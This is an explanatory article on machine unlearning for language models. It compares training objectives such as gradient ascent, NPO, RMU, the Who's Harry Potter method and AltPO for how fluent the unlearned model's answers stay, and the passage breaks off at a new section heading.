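# Keeping a Language Model's Answers Fluent After Unlearning: Training Objectives and Their Costs

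## Why unlearning can leave a model writing nonsense

Machine unlearning removes chosen knowledge from a trained model without training a new one from scratch. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, name the usual motives: laws that let people demand the deletion of their personal data, copyright in books that a model can reproduce, and the fear that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Retraining without the unwanted text would remove the knowledge, but large models cost too much to train twice. Even Llama2-7b, a fairly small model from Meta, took more than 184,000 hours of graphics-processor time to train, according to *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023). Most researchers therefore fine-tune the finished model, which means continuing its training briefly on a small amount of chosen text.

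Fine-tuning of this kind often stops the model from giving the unwanted answer, but the model may write a string of word fragments instead. The training objectives cause this, and explaining how requires some notation.

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. Repeating this step token by token produces a sentence. During training, an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss, normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that actually followed. The loss is near zero when that probability is near one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

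Unlearning divides the training examples into a forget set, whose content the model should lose, and a retain set, on which the model should behave as before. A question or passage about the removed subject is a forget prompt. Zhang and colleagues define the goal by reference to a retrained model, meaning a model trained on the retain set alone: after unlearning, the original model should behave as the retrained model does. Some papers call it the oracle or the retain model. The usual objective is a sum of two losses:

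$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The forget loss trains the model to remove the unwanted content, while the retain loss is meant to preserve everything else. The simplest retain loss continues ordinary next-token training on the retain set. Another option, retain-KL, penalizes differences between the new and original models' predictions on that set. The number λ sets the balance between the forget and retain losses. Because the retain loss covers only retain-set text, the model's behavior on a forget prompt depends mostly on the forget loss.

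### Gradient ascent

The simplest forget loss is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed. Ordinary training descends the gradient of the loss; gradient ascent climbs it, in the hope of undoing what training did. Writing $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the answer y after the prompt x, the quantity to minimize over the forget set is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

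Eldan and Russinovich give the example of using gradient ascent to make a model forget the Harry Potter novels. In one passage, Harry walks up to someone and says "Hello. My name is ___". If the next word is "Harry", gradient ascent penalizes the model for predicting it. But that prediction hardly depends on the novels, since anyone who reads English expects a character called Harry to give that name. The penalty therefore damages what the model has learned about the phrase "my name is". Most tokens in a novel also follow from grammar and context, so a loss that penalizes all of them damages the model's general language ability as well as its knowledge of the plot.

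The method also works poorly on the knowledge it is meant to remove. After the words "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the original model puts almost all its probability on "Ron" or "Hermione". The gradient is small when a probability is that high, so pushing "Ron" down takes many steps, and "Hermione" then becomes the most likely next word.

Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound. Cutting an answer's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the loss by as much as cutting it from certainty to one in a thousand. The optimizer therefore keeps changing the weights long after the answer has become practically impossible. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. In their experiments, the model's general performance fell quickly to zero, its predictions moved far from those of the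 original model, and its output turned to gibberish.

A retain loss does not reliably prevent nonsensical output. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) combined gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, then asked the model where to find the Eiffel Tower, a question unrelated to the forget set. The model correctly answered Paris, France, but continued with "work work work work work".

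### Negative preference optimization

A gentler forget loss comes from research on aligning models with human preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. It compares the model under training with a frozen reference copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

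Here σ is the sigmoid function, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that controls how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was in the reference model, and when the rejected answer becomes less likely.

An unlearning task supplies a rejected answer, namely the original text in the forget set, but no preferred one. Zhang and colleagues therefore dropped the preferred term and called what remained negative preference optimization (NPO):

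$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This loss has a floor. Its gradient equals the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied, for each example, by a weight:

$$W_\theta(x,y) = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^\beta}$$

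At the start of training the two models are identical, so the weight is 1 and NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. As the original answer becomes less likely, the weight shrinks toward zero and the example stops contributing. Zhang and colleagues proved that in a simple logistic-regression model, the parameters drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. A language model is far more complicated, but NPO showed the same stability in their experiments on one.

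NPO damages the model more slowly than gradient ascent does, but neither loss contains a term for a better reply. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) notes that DPO requires someone to specify what the model should answer instead, while NPO does not. Because probabilities sum to one, lowering the probability of one answer must raise the probability of others, but nothing in gradient ascent or NPO directs that probability toward sensible sentences.

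Zhang and colleagues found NPO's answers more readable than gradient ascent's, and their samples from NPO with a retain loss were well-formed sentences containing wrong facts. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes specific details. In *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at the answers to forget prompts and found many broken ones. When asked about the profession of an invented writer's father, one NPO model replied "bHs she San's his el friend/li/g the link' link's".

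A nonsensical reply is a problem even for a developer who wanted the fact removed. A user who asks about a person the model doesn't know should still get a readable response, and Mekala and colleagues treat failure to give one as reduced usefulness. They also raise a privacy problem. If a model writes good English on every subject but one, its gibberish on that subject reveals what the developer removed and may help an outsider infer what was in the training data.

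### Scrambling the model's activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works inside the model, on its activations: the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text and passes to the next layer. Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left\| h_\theta(x) - c\,u \right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left\| h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{frozen}}(x) \right\|^2$$

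where $h(x)$ is the activation at one chosen layer, u is a random direction fixed before training, c sets how far to push along it, and α plays the part of λ. On forget text, training drives the activation toward the same arbitrary point whatever the words were; on retain text, it keeps the activation where the original model had it. The later layers then receive almost no information about a forget prompt. Dang and colleagues show that if every forget activation lands at that point plus a little random noise, the logits also become approximately random, and they argue that this lowers the model's confidence in its tokens and yields wrong or nonsensical replies. The derivation assumes near-perfect steering, so they checked it on Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Over 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity they recorded the highest logit at each of 30 generated tokens,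 and after RMU these values clustered around a lower peak than in the original model.

### The two standard tests

Researchers mostly compare unlearning methods on two benchmarks, and neither of them was designed to catch gibberish.

To build TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, Maini, Feng and colleagues (*TOFU*, 2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. A model is fine-tuned on all 4,000 pairs and must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). Because the authors do not exist, this data is the model's only source of information about them, and producing a retrained model by fine-tuning a fresh copy on the remaining authors takes little compute. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the field's de facto testbed, and *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) still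 relies on it.

TOFU reports two main scores, forget quality and model utility. Forget quality is based on the truth ratio, which is the average probability the model gives to several false answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the true one, with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models across the forget set, and the p-value of that test is the forget quality. Researchers usually count a value above 0.05 as success, because the test then finds no significant difference between the two models. Model utility combines the probability of correct answers, the word overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers, and the truth ratio, all measured on the retained authors, real authors and general facts.

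Mekala and colleagues point out that an unlearning method can score well on both forget quality and model utility while leaving the model's answers to forget prompts unreadable. This is possible because forget quality uses only the probabilities of sentences written in advance, and model utility uses only questions from outside the forget set.

The nonsense comes from the unlearning method, since a retrained model also lacks the facts but can still write fluently. Yuan and colleagues asked such a model about the parents of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, the invented writer whose father's profession the NPO model gave as word fragments. It answered that the father was a makeup artist and the mother a research scientist. This is false (the invented father is a civil engineer), but it is normal English.

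In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of hazardous knowledge with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. An unlearned model should fall to about that level while keeping its scores on general tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. The forget set is a collection of related documents, since the aim is to remove a whole field of knowledge. Dang and colleagues credit the same team with the unlearning method RMU, which *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses on WMDP as the baseline to outperform.

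WMDP scores a model by taking whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest logit, so the model never has to write a sentence. Li and colleagues even took gibberish as a sign of resilience. They ran an automated search for prompts that would extract the hazardous answer from a model they had unlearned with a method based on its activations. The search succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500. Their view is reasonable for a developer concerned only with misuse, but gibberish doesn't help a student with a harmless question about viruses.

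### Measuring fluency

A text's perplexity under a language model is higher when the model assigns its tokens a lower average probability. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) measured reverse perplexity (R-PPL) by having the unlearned model write up to 500 tokens in response to WMDP questions, then computing the perplexity of that text under a different model, Llama3.1-8B. They treat a lower score as a sign of more fluent text, and call fluency on the erased subject "seamlessness".

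Mekala and colleagues found that reverse perplexity rates repetitive nonsense as probable text. Once a text has repeated a phrase several times, another repetition is easy to predict. This may explain some odd results from Gandikota and colleagues. RMU raised Zephyr-7B's score from 6.0 to 24.8, as one would expect from garbled output, but it lowered Llama3-8B's score from 9.1 to 4.1 while reducing its MMLU accuracy from 62.1% to 40.1%. Repetition is a likelier explanation for the lower score than better prose. Yuan and colleagues offer a partial remedy, token entropy, which measures the variety of tokens in an answer and falls when the answer repeats itself.

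The alternative is to have a judge read the answers. For their Forget Utility score, Mekala and colleagues gave each forget prompt and its answer to GPT-4o mini, which marked the answer 1 if it was coherent, plausible and consistent with the question, and 0 otherwise. A false answer or a clear refusal can score 1, but an answer that garbles the name of the person in the question scores 0. When a model was trained to forget 10% of TOFU's authors using NPO with a retain loss, its model utility did not fall (0.64, against 0.62 before unlearning), but only about 20% of its answers to forget prompts scored 1.

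### Four answers to an open question

Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU all leave open what a model should say after forgetting, and researchers have proposed four answers.

- **A plausible substitute:** the model should give a different but fitting word or fact, as a model that had never seen the material might.
- **An admission of ignorance:** the model should reply with "I don't know" or something like it.
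- **Coherent text without expertise:** the model should write readable prose that the original model would not classify as showing knowledge of the subject.
- **Nothing in particular:** the model may say anything that does not reveal the removed content, so long as additional loss terms protect its other text.

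## Replacing each telling word: Who's Harry Potter

The idea that a model should give a plausible substitute goes back to *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), in which Eldan and Russinovich tried to make Llama2-7b forget J.K. Rowling's novels. They wanted to imitate a model retrained without the books. For every token in the novels, they asked what such a model would have predicted next, and called this the generic prediction. Llama2-7b tends to continue "Harry Potter studies" with "magic", but a model that had never seen the name might continue with "art" or "at the local elementary school".

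Once the generic predictions are available, unlearning becomes ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model reads the original text and learns to predict the generic token at each position. Training changes little where grammar alone decides the next word, because the generic prediction is close to what the model already predicts. When the next word depends on the plot, training shifts probability from a word such as "Ron" to a specific replacement that fits the sentence, which gradient ascent and NPO don't provide. *CiPO* (2026), a method for models that write out their reasoning, also trains on replacements, but for whole answers instead of single tokens.

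The retrained model does not exist, so Eldan and Russinovich had to estimate its predictions. They combined two estimates, one from a model with more knowledge of the books and one from a text with fewer references to them.

### Training further on the books

Nobody has a simple way to remove a book from a model, but it is easy to train the model further on that book. Eldan and Russinovich trained the chat version of Llama2-7b for three more passes over the forget set to produce what they call the reinforced model. The set held 2.1 million tokens from the novels and 1 million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them. The reinforced model continues "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione, although nothing in the prompt mentions the books.

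A token whose logit rises during this extra training probably owes part of its score to the novels. The generic prediction therefore lowers the logit of each such token:

$$g = b - \alpha\,\max(0,\; r - b)$$

Here b is the token's logit in the original model, r is its logit in the reinforced model, and g is the resulting generic logit. The maximum is zero whenever r is no larger than b, so the formula lowers a token's logit only if reinforcement raised it. Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5 and used the token with the highest generic logit as the training label.

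Take a scene in which Harry leaves Dumbledore's office with news and goes to find someone. Suppose that the original model's logits for the next word are 10 for "Ron", 9 for "Hermione" and 6 for "her", and that the reinforced model's are 12, 11 and 6. (The numbers are invented for illustration.) Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Ron:}\quad & 10 - 5 \times 2 = 0\\
\text{Hermione:}\quad & 9 - 5 \times 2 = -1\\
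\text{her:}\quad & 6 - 5 \times 0 = 6
\end{aligned}$$

The label becomes "her", which fits the sentence and gives nothing away.

Now suppose that the extra training taught the model that Harry is looking for Hermione in this scene. The reinforced logits might then be 9.5 for "Ron", 11 for "Hermione" and 6 for "her". The logit for "Ron" fell, so the formula leaves it at 10. "Hermione" drops to −1, "her" stays at 6, and the label is still "Ron". Among these three words, the probability of "Ron" rises from about 72% to 98%, because "Hermione", the only other likely word, now has almost no probability.

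Eldan and Russinovich noticed this failure and a more common one. When a prompt already names a major character, the original model assigns its predicted next word such a high probability that further training hardly changes its logits, so the subtraction has almost no effect.

### A dictionary of replacements

"Who's Harry Potter" used GPT-4 to find names and expressions peculiar to the books in random passages from the forget set, and to suggest a substitute for each that would still make sense in context. Merging the results produced a dictionary of about 1,500 entries, in which "Hogwarts" becomes "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" becomes "Skyball", "Ron" becomes "Tom" and "Harry" becomes "Jon". A program makes these replacements in a passage, and the original model then predicts each next token of the translated version. Without the original names, its predictions depend much less on the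 plot.

A cruder approach would be to swap the list of numbers that represents "Harry" inside the model for the one that represents "Jon". Eldan and Russinovich rejected this because a user could make the same swap in a prompt and then reverse it in the answer. They wanted to break the link between Harry Potter and Hogwarts, so they fine-tuned the model on the original text, names included, and changed only the labels.

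The full procedure runs as follows:

1. Divide the forget set into blocks of 512 tokens and translate each block with the dictionary.
2. Run the original model on the translated block. Its logits serve as b in the formula.
3. Run the reinforced model on the untranslated block to obtain r.
4. Combine the two and take the top token at each position as the label.
5. Fine-tune the original model on the untranslated block with these labels.

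This fixes the second example. Suppose the original model gives "Ron" a logit of 2, "Hermione" 1 and "her" 6 on the translated passage. The reinforced logits are still 9.5, 11 and 6. "Ron" now falls to 2 − 5 × 7.5 = −35.5 and "Hermione" to 1 − 5 × 10 = −49, while "her" stays at 6 and becomes the label.

In a sample block that Eldan and Russinovich printed, the label for one "Ron" is "her", the label for one "Harry" is "Jack", and the label for the first piece of "Ravenclaw" is "the". The label for "wands" is "gaze" in a sentence where the characters direct their wands into every corner. The labels do not form sentences when read in a row, because each one only has to fit the original words before it. This should do little harm when the model writes, because it then continues from the words it has produced.

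### Names that repeat

In a line such as "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", the translation dictionary changes both names to "Jon". During fine-tuning, the model would still read the first "Harry" unchanged but learn to end the sentence with "Jon". Eldan and Russinovich found that training on such labels made the model's completions inconsistent.

"Who's Harry Potter" counts only the first appearance of a dictionary term in each block toward the loss. It also lowers the logits of replacements for terms that have already appeared, so that "Jon" is less likely to become a label in a passage where "Harry" has just appeared.

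Llama 2 splits "Harry" into tokens differently depending on whether a space comes before it, and a replacement may have more tokens than the original term. The program therefore records how positions in the translated block correspond to positions in the original.

### What the model lost and what it kept

Fine-tuning took about one hour of GPU time. To measure how much knowledge of the books remained in the model, Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 write 300 prompts based on random passages and then classify the model's completions. A completion that revealed details unique to the books counted five times as much as one that only mentioned wizards or fantasy unprompted. Lucky guesses did not count. The resulting familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.040 in the first 20 training steps and to 0.007 by step 80, where it stayed until step 120. Because GPT-4 graded inaccurately, they also checked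 the final model's completions by hand. A second score, the probability that the model assigned to telling next words in 30 prompts, fell from 0.244 to 0.006.

Unlearning reduced general ability only slightly. The table gives accuracy on seven standard tests of science knowledge, reading and common sense. The last column shows a version trained with the dictionary but without the reinforced model (α = 0), which Eldan and Russinovich tuned until its familiarity score matched that of the full method.

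| Test | Original model | Full method, 120 steps | Dictionary alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-challenge | 0.440 | 0.414 | 0.40 |
| ARC-easy | 0.744 | 0.724 | 0.70 |
| BoolQ | 0.807 | 0.796 | 0.79 |
| HellaSwag | 0.577 | 0.557 | 0.54 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.338 | 0.328 | 0.33 |
| PIQA | 0.767 | 0.760 | 0.75 |
| WinoGrande | 0.663 | 0.657 | 0.61 |

The dictionary alone is therefore enough to produce forgetting, though with somewhat greater side effects. The reinforced model is not enough on its own, since it never lowered the familiarity score by more than a factor of 0.3, whatever the settings, and had no effect on basic prompts such as the one about Harry's best friends.

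*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark, supports that finding. It tested a version of the method without the dictionary or fine-tuning, which instead subtracts the reinforced model's influence from the next-token probabilities as the model writes. This nearly ended word-for-word recitation of the Harry Potter books, cutting overlap with the original text from 99.8 to 18.0 on a 100-point scale. But the score for answering questions about the books fell only from 59.4 to 55.7, while a model retrained without the books scored 28.9. The *MUSE* results for "Who's Harry Potter" therefore describe only the weaker half of the method.

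Other methods nevertheless subtract logits to correct the model's output as it writes, leaving the weights unchanged. *UCD* (2025) proves that under idealized conditions a subtraction of this kind recovers the retrained model's probabilities exactly. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) adjusts the large model's logits using the difference between two small models, which stand in for the retrained and the original model.

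Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks in their own model. When asked for famous fictional schools, it listed "Hogwarts School for Magic" and placed it in a "Harry Hex" series by Sarah Pinborough. It also still gave "Mudblood" as the wizarding insult for people with non-magical parents. Eldan and Russinovich judged that none of the leaks required having read the novels. They suspected that the knowledge came from training text on topics such as merchandise and theme parks, which their forget set did not cover. They released the model and invited others to look for more leaks, and *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) soon reported that removing Harry Potter was harder than they had claimed.

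None of these scores measures fluency. The familiarity score measures traces of the books, and the seven tests only require the model to choose among given answers. The evidence for readable output is a set of examples, though they are good ones. When asked who Harry Potter is, the unlearned model called him "a British actor, writer, and director". It said his two best friends were "a talking cat and a dragon", and it continued "Ron and Hermione went" with "to the park to play some basketball". These outputs are normal English, unlike the word fragments NPO can produce.

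It is also false, and a user could easily believe the part about the actor. In a blog post on the work, Eldan and Russinovich attribute such fabrications to Llama 2 itself, which often makes up answers about unfamiliar subjects. This defense fits their aim, since a retrained Llama 2 would presumably make things up too.

### The need for distinctive names

The Harry Potter novels suit this method unusually well because they are full of invented words, which a program can find and replace without disturbing the rest of the sentence. Eldan and Russinovich expected more trouble with non-fiction, which has fewer unique terms and often conveys ideas, concepts or cultural perspectives. They were unsure whether the method could remove those. A chapter on how viruses spread, for example, has no invented names to replace, and replacing "virus" with another noun would make most of its sentences false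 or meaningless.

"Who's Harry Potter" acknowledges that GPT-4 already knew the books, which may have helped it compile the dictionary. In preliminary experiments, GPT-4 could still pick out telling terms in unfamiliar text. To catch expressions it might miss, the paper suggests counting unusually frequent word sequences, but does not test this.

The *MUSE* results on BBC news articles suggest how the reinforced half behaves on non-fiction. The score for questions about the forgotten articles fell from 63.9 to 21.2, well below the retrained model's 33.1. But the score for articles the model should have kept also fell, from 55.2 to 28.3. Both sets were random samples of the same news coverage, so further training on one probably raised the logits of words common to both, and the subtraction then removed those words from answers about either set. A dictionary might have helped separate the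 two, though Lee and colleagues did not try one.

Even in the Harry Potter books, names are only part of what makes the text recognizable. *Who is Harry Potter?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a story about a school of sorcery with lion, eagle, badger and snake houses still reads as a knock-off. The original model would continue such a story in the manner of the books, so its predictions would carry their plot and style into the labels. The post predicts, for instance, that the unlearned model will favor schools with four houses over schools with three or five.

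The post's author didn't test this prediction, but the dictionary gives it some support. "House-elves" become "magic servants" and "Apparition" becomes "Teleportation", so the translated text is still about magic. Some published completions are too. The unlearned model produced "the Academy of Magic" for the goblin-run bank in Diagon Alley and "Magic Express" for the bus that rescues stranded wizards. These completions are weak evidence, because both prompts mention wizards and any model would probably respond with something about magic.

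How much such leaks matter depends on the purpose of unlearning. One commenter on the post observed that a company worried about copyright would be satisfied with a knock-off just different enough to avoid a lawsuit. Russinovich and Salem (2025) later pursued this narrower aim in *Obliviate*, trying only to stop a model from reciting text while still letting it answer questions about Harry Potter.

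Their method needs neither a dictionary nor a reinforced model. It selects tokens at regular intervals in the protected text, one after every five in their main tests. At each selected position, it takes the model's ten most likely next tokens, deletes the top one, which the model would otherwise have recited, and trains the model toward the other nine. At all other positions, a KL penalty keeps the predictions as they were. The method skips any token the model gives a probability of 100%, because the other candidates would be arbitrary and could push the model toward nonsense.

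Switching from "Ron" to "Hermione" counted as a failure in 2023, but it is harmless here because it already breaks the recitation. On articles that four models had memorized, the longest word sequence shared with the original fell from more than 360 words to four or five. Scores on general tests stayed within 1% of their earlier values.

### Averaging over many names

In *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) kept the name replacement, dropped the reinforced model and asked why changing names works. They also defined a more precise task called targeted unlearning. Given a document about a person, the model should forget that person but keep everything else the document mentions. For example, after unlearning Wilhelm Wattenbach, a German historian born in Rantzau, the model should no longer know his birthplace but should still know that Rantzau is in Holstein.

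Their explanation comes from causal inference, the study of how to separate causes from mere correlations. In a biography, the facts of Wattenbach's life (call them E) influence both the text so far (X) and the next word (Y). E is therefore a confounder: it creates a connection between X and Y beyond what the words of X would justify. To remove that connection, one can imagine many worlds in which Wattenbach led a different life, and average the predictions over them:

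$$p(Y \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_e p(Y \mid X=x, E=e)\,p(E=e)$$

The notation $do(X=x)$ means that the text is fixed by hand, so the facts of Wattenbach's life no longer influence it. A language model has learned only the facts of the real world, but replacing Wattenbach's name with someone else's yields a prediction based on a different life. In this account, replacing words using the 2023 dictionary gives a single term of the sum.

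Liu and colleagues made three changes on this basis. They average the model's predictions over 20 little-known or invented names, such as Paul Marston, where Eldan and Russinovich used one replacement per term. They add an instruction to complete the passage about the replacement person, because the text may still contain facts that conflict with the new name. And wherever the document mentions Wattenbach, they move the replacement name's probability back to his own name. A student model, which starts as a copy of the original, then learns to match the averaged probabilities of all tokens on the untranslated document, while the 2023 method used only the most likely token.

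Restoring the name addresses the same inconsistency that Eldan and Russinovich worked around by skipping repeated terms. Without this step, a model trained to forget the actress Dany Robin, with Donald Trump as the replacement, gave Trump's birth name when asked for hers.

For their main test, Liu and colleagues chose 100 people whose Wikipedia pages are seldom read but about whom Llama2-7b-chat could answer questions. GPT-4 and a Llama 3.1 model graded the answers. In the table, the best possible score for privacy and quality is 1. Quality measures fluency and relevance regardless of truth, and a polite refusal can earn full marks. The last column gives the share of answers in which the model said the information was unavailable.

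| Version | Privacy (GPT-4) | Quality (GPT-4) | Quality (Llama 3.1) | Information unavailable (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 name replacement | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Revised, one name | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Revised, 20 names | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

The top row gives the fluency measurement missing from the 2023 paper, but Liu and colleagues had to rebuild the method themselves and left out the reinforced model. Both graders preferred the version with 20 names. GPT-4 rated the version with one name slightly below the 2023 method, while Llama 3.1 rated it well above.

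The three versions also give different answers about Benedetto Varchi, a humanist, historian and poet. The 2023 method produced a description of him as a Swiss-Italian mathematician, physicist and engineer, and the one-name revision produced one of a Swiss-Italian physician. The model trained with 20 names gave an apology and a statement that it could find no information about him. It was never trained to refuse, since its training text consisted only of Wikipedia pages. Liu and colleagues explain that averaging over many lives leaves no particular fact likely, so replies like "I don't know" become the most likely.

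Averaging cannot be the whole explanation, since 82% of the one-name version's answers already reported that information was missing. The added instruction also contributes, because removing it made invented answers more common. The benefit of averaging was clearest when the model had to forget only two people.

The revised method uses no retain set and trains in under ten minutes on two GPUs, though the model still loses some unrelated knowledge. The results also show that name replacement works on non-fiction when the facts are about a named person. It remains unclear whether it works on ideas and concepts, which have no name to replace. Liu and colleagues also left out celebrities, because facts about them appear in too many documents to remove without damaging the model.

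When the model had to forget 10% of the authors in TOFU, the rebuilt 2023 method failed the usual test of forget quality, and both revised versions scored higher than every other method in the comparison. But the version with one name came closer than the version with 20 to a model retrained without the text. A retrained model still strongly favors some answers over others, even if they are wrong, whereas averaging makes the true answer and its alternatives about equally likely. Adding names therefore makes answers that admit ignorance more likely, but it also moves the model further from the retrained one.

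## Training on whole substitute answers

Replacing names works one token at a time and needs a name to replace. Later methods avoid both limits by having a language model write a different answer to the whole question, which researchers then train on. Mekala and colleagues introduced one such method, alternate preference optimization (AltPO), in 2024. They present it as a simplification of the Harry Potter method, since nobody has to pick out the telling words when the new answer already fits the question.

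### Why the target should resemble the model's own output

An alternative is to train the model to answer every forget prompt with a fixed refusal such as "I don't know". Mekala and colleagues argue that this does needless damage because a refusal is so unlike what the model would otherwise write. Before unlearning, a model fine-tuned on TOFU answers a question about an invented author's parents with a full sentence that lists two jobs. It gives "I don't know" almost no probability, so making that answer likely takes large changes to the weights. A substitute answer that keeps the sentence and changes the jobs needs large changes in probability at only a few tokens.

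*CiPO* adds that training on a refusal template can be unstable because the template has low entropy, meaning that the model must put nearly all the probability on one wording, whatever the question. In *CiPO*, the reasoning model writes its own target, first a false answer and then a chain of reasoning that leads to it, so the target already has the model's style and vocabulary.

### AltPO

Mekala and colleagues show the model a question from the forget set with its true answer and instruct it to rewrite the answer with different but plausible facts. They leave example rewrites out of the prompt because including them had biased the results, and they generate five answers per question.

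One TOFU question is about the occupations of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents. In the original answer, the father is a civil engineer and the mother is unemployed. In the five substitute answers, the parents are a florist and a renowned chef, a renowned chef and a leading scientist (in two answers), a dentist and a financial advisor, and an audiologist and a veterinarian.

Each substitute $y_a$ then forms a pair with the original answer $y_f$ to the same question $x_f$. The loss is DPO with the substitute as the preferred answer, plus ordinary next-token training on the retain set:

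$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AltPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_a}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_a)}{\rho(y_f)}\right)\right] - w_r \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x_r)$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is the ratio of an answer's probability in the model being trained to its probability in the reference model, $(x_r, y_r)$ is a question and answer from the retain set, and $w_r$ plays the part of λ.

With the florist answer as the substitute and β = 0.1, both ratios start at 1, so the sigmoid's input is 0. The gradient then equals that of ordinary training on the florist answer plus gradient ascent on the civil engineer answer, each with a weight of 1. In an invented example, if training later made the florist answer about 150 times as likely as before ($e^5$) and the original about 500 million times less likely ($e^{20}$), the sigmoid's input would be 0.1 × 25 = 2.5, and both weights would shrink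 to about 0.15. The weight on lowering the original answer's probability shrinks as it does in NPO, but AltPO also moves probability toward a readable sentence.

After unlearning, the model answered that the father was a well-known actor and the mother a dedicated military officer. Neither job appears in any of the five substitute answers, so in this case at least, the model had not memorized one of them.

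Mekala and colleagues use several substitutes because a model trained on only one tends to repeat it confidently and so spreads misinformation. When they unlearned 10% of TOFU's authors with one, two, five and ten substitutes per question, the model's average probability for its own answers to forget prompts was 0.87, 0.83, 0.78 and 0.65, compared with 0.89 for the retrained model. Forget quality was 0.06, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.25. It may have declined at ten for the same reason as in the name-replacement experiments, where averaging over 20 names moved the model away from the retrained one. Mekala and colleagues suggest that a developer could screen out low-confidence answers as the model generates them, but they did not test this.

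They also removed or replaced the parts of the method one at a time. In the table, Forget Utility is GPT-4o mini's rating of the answers to forget prompts.

| Version | Forget quality | Model utility | Forget Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| AltPO without the term against the original answer | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary training on substitutes only | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.63 | 0.87 |
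| Ordinary training on substitutes, gradient ascent on originals | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| DPO with refusals as the preferred answers | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| AltPO with substitutes from a model that never saw TOFU | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

Training toward the substitutes alone gave readable answers but almost no forgetting by TOFU's measure. The model had learned new answers without losing the old ones. Plain gradient ascent on the original answers produced forgetting, but about half of the model's answers became incoherent or inconsistent. The DPO loss therefore matters as well as the choice of target.

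The row for refusals supports the argument about familiar targets. When asked about the profession of an invented writer's father, one model trained on refusals replied "hh alloof. hopefully." But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity, because the substitutes are also specific to each question and there are five of them.

The substitutes need not come from the model itself. In the last row, they came from the base version of Llama2-7b, which had not been trained on the invented authors and so could not leak their details. This helps because a model trained on the true details sometimes repeats them, and it seems to have varied the wording more than the facts in one example. The question was how the professions of Rajeev Majumdar's parents influenced the author's work, and four of the five substitutes mention painting and writing but differ on which parent did which.

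In these tests, models trained with AltPO never gave nonsensical answers, though they sometimes changed the name of the person in the question. The method requires a forget set of questions and answers, so a novel or a textbook would first have to be converted into that format. Mekala and colleagues tested it only on TOFU, with two models.

### When invented facts contradict each other

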